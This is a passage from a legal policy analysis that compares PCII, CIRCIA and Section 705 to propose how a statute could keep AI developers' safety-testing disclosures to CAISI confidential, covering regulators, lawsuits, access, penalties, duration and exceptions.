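None of the three regimes deals clearly with a regulator that hears about the safeguard report and then subpoenas the developer's test logs. The wording of Latta's amendment on derived information would cover an official's summary of the report. It is less clear whether that wording would cover the logs, which existed before the report and would reveal the same facts.

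Regulators should be able to investigate a flaw using evidence they gather themselves, since otherwise a developer could shield itself from investigation by disclosing the flaw to CAISI. But the statute could forbid testers from telling regulators about a flaw. It could also require an agency that brings a case about a disclosed flaw to state in writing how it learned of the flaw. A judge could exclude the logs if officials had deliberately broken the rule.

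This would be weaker than the *Kastigar* rule, because the developer would have to prove a violation and an accidental remark would not ruin a case. But the written statement would give the developer something to check, which neither PCII nor CIRCIA does.

### Courts

CIRCIA also has the best wording for lawsuits. Under that wording, if hackers used the developer's model to attack a customer, the customer could demand the test logs in a lawsuit but not the safeguard report.

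In an AI statute, Congress should add an exception for lies to the government, so that officials could use the report to prove that the developer knowingly gave a federal buyer a false certification.

PCII and CIRCIA both preserve legal privileges, and an AI statute could copy either. It should also protect the developer from suits over the submission, because the safeguard report names two customers that may have asked for secrecy. CIRCIA's narrow protection against such suits would be enough. Warner's bill would also bar suits over information that companies share with each other through its threat exchange, but government testing does not require that protection.

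### Access and penalties

PCII's rule that readers must need the information is a good starting point, but PCII also requires them to have homeland security responsibilities, which could exclude a chemist who tests models. An AI statute should admit people who test the model, help repair it or defend against the attack, and exclude staff who bring enforcement cases. CAISI should keep a list of everyone who receives the data, because without one a developer would struggle to show that testers had tipped off a regulator.

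Model weights need stricter treatment than reports. An agency should take a copy of the weights only if it can't run the test remotely. It should hold the copy on a system that meets the federal security standard for data whose exposure could cause severe or catastrophic harm, and delete it when the test ends. Warner's bill calls for testing in "a secure environment" but sets none of these conditions.

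Section 705 has the most useful penalty because it applies to any person, including the contractors, state employees and trusted partners whom PCII's penalty does not cover. A maximum of one year in prison may be enough for most leaks. For leaks of weights and working attack methods, Congress could adopt the five-year maximum from tax law.

The statute should require the government to tell the developer about a suspected leak within 72 hours, the same time CIRCIA gives companies to report an incident. The statute should also let employees reveal misconduct to the press as long as they do not reveal how to carry out an attack.

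### Duration

PCII's permanent protection would last too long for reports on obsolete models. Congress could let the testing program expire after three years, as in the Great American draft, if it added a savings clause like the one in the 2015 act.

Each kind of information would then need its own limit:

- **Customer names:** until the developer or the customer announces the relationship.
- **Success rates of attacks:** until a repair works or a fixed period ends, whichever comes first.
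- **Attack methods:** for as long as they work on models that people still use, with a review every five years.
- **Security arrangements:** for as long as the developer relies on them, with the same review.

At each review, the developer should have to explain why the information is still dangerous. If the developer has gone out of business, CAISI could decide on its own.

### Exceptions for danger, crime, Congress and the public

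An AI statute should copy CIRCIA's exception for specific threats of serious harm. It should also state that the exception overrides the limits on regulators, because CIRCIA leaves this unclear. Commerce could then order a developer to withdraw its model if criminals were already using the method in the safeguard report. A senior official should first have to describe the threat in writing and tell the developer, so that officials could not quietly treat every flaw as an emergency.

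The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) statute has the best exceptions for disclosure to criminal investigators and Congress. But it only permits officials to share information with Congress, and an AI statute should require them to report serious unfixed flaws.

None of the three regimes requires agencies to publish their conclusions, so Congress would have to write that clause itself. CAISI could publish its conclusions about each model after a fixed delay, leaving out the details of attacks. The Great American draft would have CAISI publish only aggregate findings from audits.

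### The three regimes and the proposed clauses

| Feature | PCII | CIRCIA | Section 705 | Proposed AI statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Infrastructure security information | Incident and ransom payment reports | Whatever the government obtains under the section | What developers supply for tests and what testers produce |
| Reason for submission | Voluntary | Required or voluntary | A request or demand under the section | Any |
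| FOIA | Exemption 3 | Exemption 3 | Probably Exemption 4 only | Exemption 3 |
| State records laws | Override for copies a state receives | Override for all reports | No rule | Override for copies a state or public partner receives |
| Use by regulators | No unrelated regulation | No regulation based solely on a report | No limit | No penalty or order based on a flaw the developer disclosed first |
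| Derivative use | Unclear | Largely allowed | Allowed | Allowed unless officials deliberately tipped off the regulator |
| Lawsuits | No direct use in civil actions | No discovery or use as evidence | No express rule | CIRCIA's rule, except for lies to the government |
| Readers | Trained users who need to know | Appropriate agencies, within 24 hours | No clear limit within government | People who test, repair or defend, on a recorded list |
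| Who commits a crime by leaking | Federal employees | Nobody under its own terms | Any person | Any person |
| Duration | Permanent | Permanent | Ends if the act lapses | Varies by type of information and survives a sunset |
| Publication | Warnings that hide the submitter | Anonymous warnings and trends | If the President finds secrecy harms national defense | CAISI's conclusions, after a delay |

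### Which features matter most

The limit on regulators looks necessary, because existing law keeps most of what developers write from the public but not from officials. A savings clause is also necessary, because a developer can't take back a report when the law expires. The exceptions for danger, Congress and publication are necessary too. Without them, the government could be unable to act on a serious flaw, and the public could be unable to learn that it had failed to act.

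Other features would be useful, but developers could manage without them. Exemption 3 would protect CAISI's findings more reliably than a cooperative research agreement, and possibly for longer. The rule on lawsuits would encourage frank writing, though plaintiffs could still get the underlying records. Prompt notice of leaks and a penalty that covers everyone would make careless handling less likely, but neither would stop a foreign hacker.

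Congress could leave out PCII's labels and validation procedure, which would add paperwork to a program with only a handful of developers. It could also leave out secrecy for the submitter's identity, since CAISI publicly announces its testing agreements. A confidentiality statute also doesn't need the broad liability protection that OpenAI requested in 2025. That protection would excuse harm caused by a model, whereas the statute is meant only to stop an honest report from making the developer's position worse.

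### A minimal and a strong statute

A minimal statute would exempt developers' submissions from FOIA, limit regulators' use of them, and include the savings clause and the exceptions. A strong one would add Exemption 3 protection for CAISI's findings, the court rule, the derivative-use rules, the wider penalties and notice of leaks. The table applies both versions to the developer that is a month from release.

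| Event | Minimal statute | Strong statute |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist requests the safeguard report | CAISI withholds it | CAISI withholds it |
| A journalist requests CAISI's data on how often the method works | CAISI may have to release it at once | CAISI withholds it until a repair works or the time limit ends |
| The export control bureau wants to order the model's withdrawal | It can't rely on the report unless there is a specific, serious threat | Same, and it must disclose how it learned of the flaw |
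| A hacked customer sues and demands the report | The developer probably has to produce it | The developer can withhold it but must produce its logs |
| A contractor leaks the method | Prosecutors may have no suitable charge | The contractor faces prison, and the developer hears within 72 hours |
| The statute expires a year later | The report stays protected | The report and CAISI's findings stay protected |

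The minimal version would address the developer's most urgent worry, being ordered to withdraw the model just as it goes on sale. The strong version would matter more to a company whose lawyers mainly fear lawsuits. It would also deny a useful document to the hacked customer, who had no say in whether the developer released the model with a half-finished repair.

Given the thin evidence that confidentiality brings in more information, Congress could reasonably start with the minimal version. If developers still left out serious flaws and blamed the risk of lawsuits, Congress would have a better reason to add the court rule.

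### What contracts can do without Congress

A developer and CAISI could secure many protections by agreement. A cooperative research agreement could protect CAISI's own findings for up to five years, and an express promise of confidentiality would strengthen the developer's claim to Exemption 4. The agreement could also require remote testing, name the people who may read the safeguard report, set a date for deleting copies, and require prompt notice of leaks.

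An agreement might even limit how regulators use a developer's disclosures. CAISI and the export control bureau are both in the Commerce Department, so the Commerce Secretary could promise that the bureau would not use the disclosures against the developer. A court would probably read such a promise narrowly, because judges are reluctant to find that the government has bargained away its power to protect national security. A later Secretary could also decline to renew the agreement. The unpublished testing framework may already contain similar limits, since the June executive order calls for requirements on "use".

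A contract can't change the rights of people who didn't sign it, so CAISI cannot promise that a judge will reject a FOIA request, that the FTC or a state attorney general will ignore what it learns, or that a hacked customer will not obtain the report in discovery. A contract also cannot make a leak a crime. If CAISI broke its own promise, the developer could probably sue for money, but the court that hears most contract claims against the government can rarely order an agency to keep a secret.

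Only Congress can bind regulators across the government, override state records laws, keep a report out of court and create new penalties. It is also the only body that can reliably require publication of CAISI's conclusions. CAISI and a developer could agree to publish them, but neither has much reason to insist on it, and the hospitals and researchers who would benefit have no part in the negotiation.
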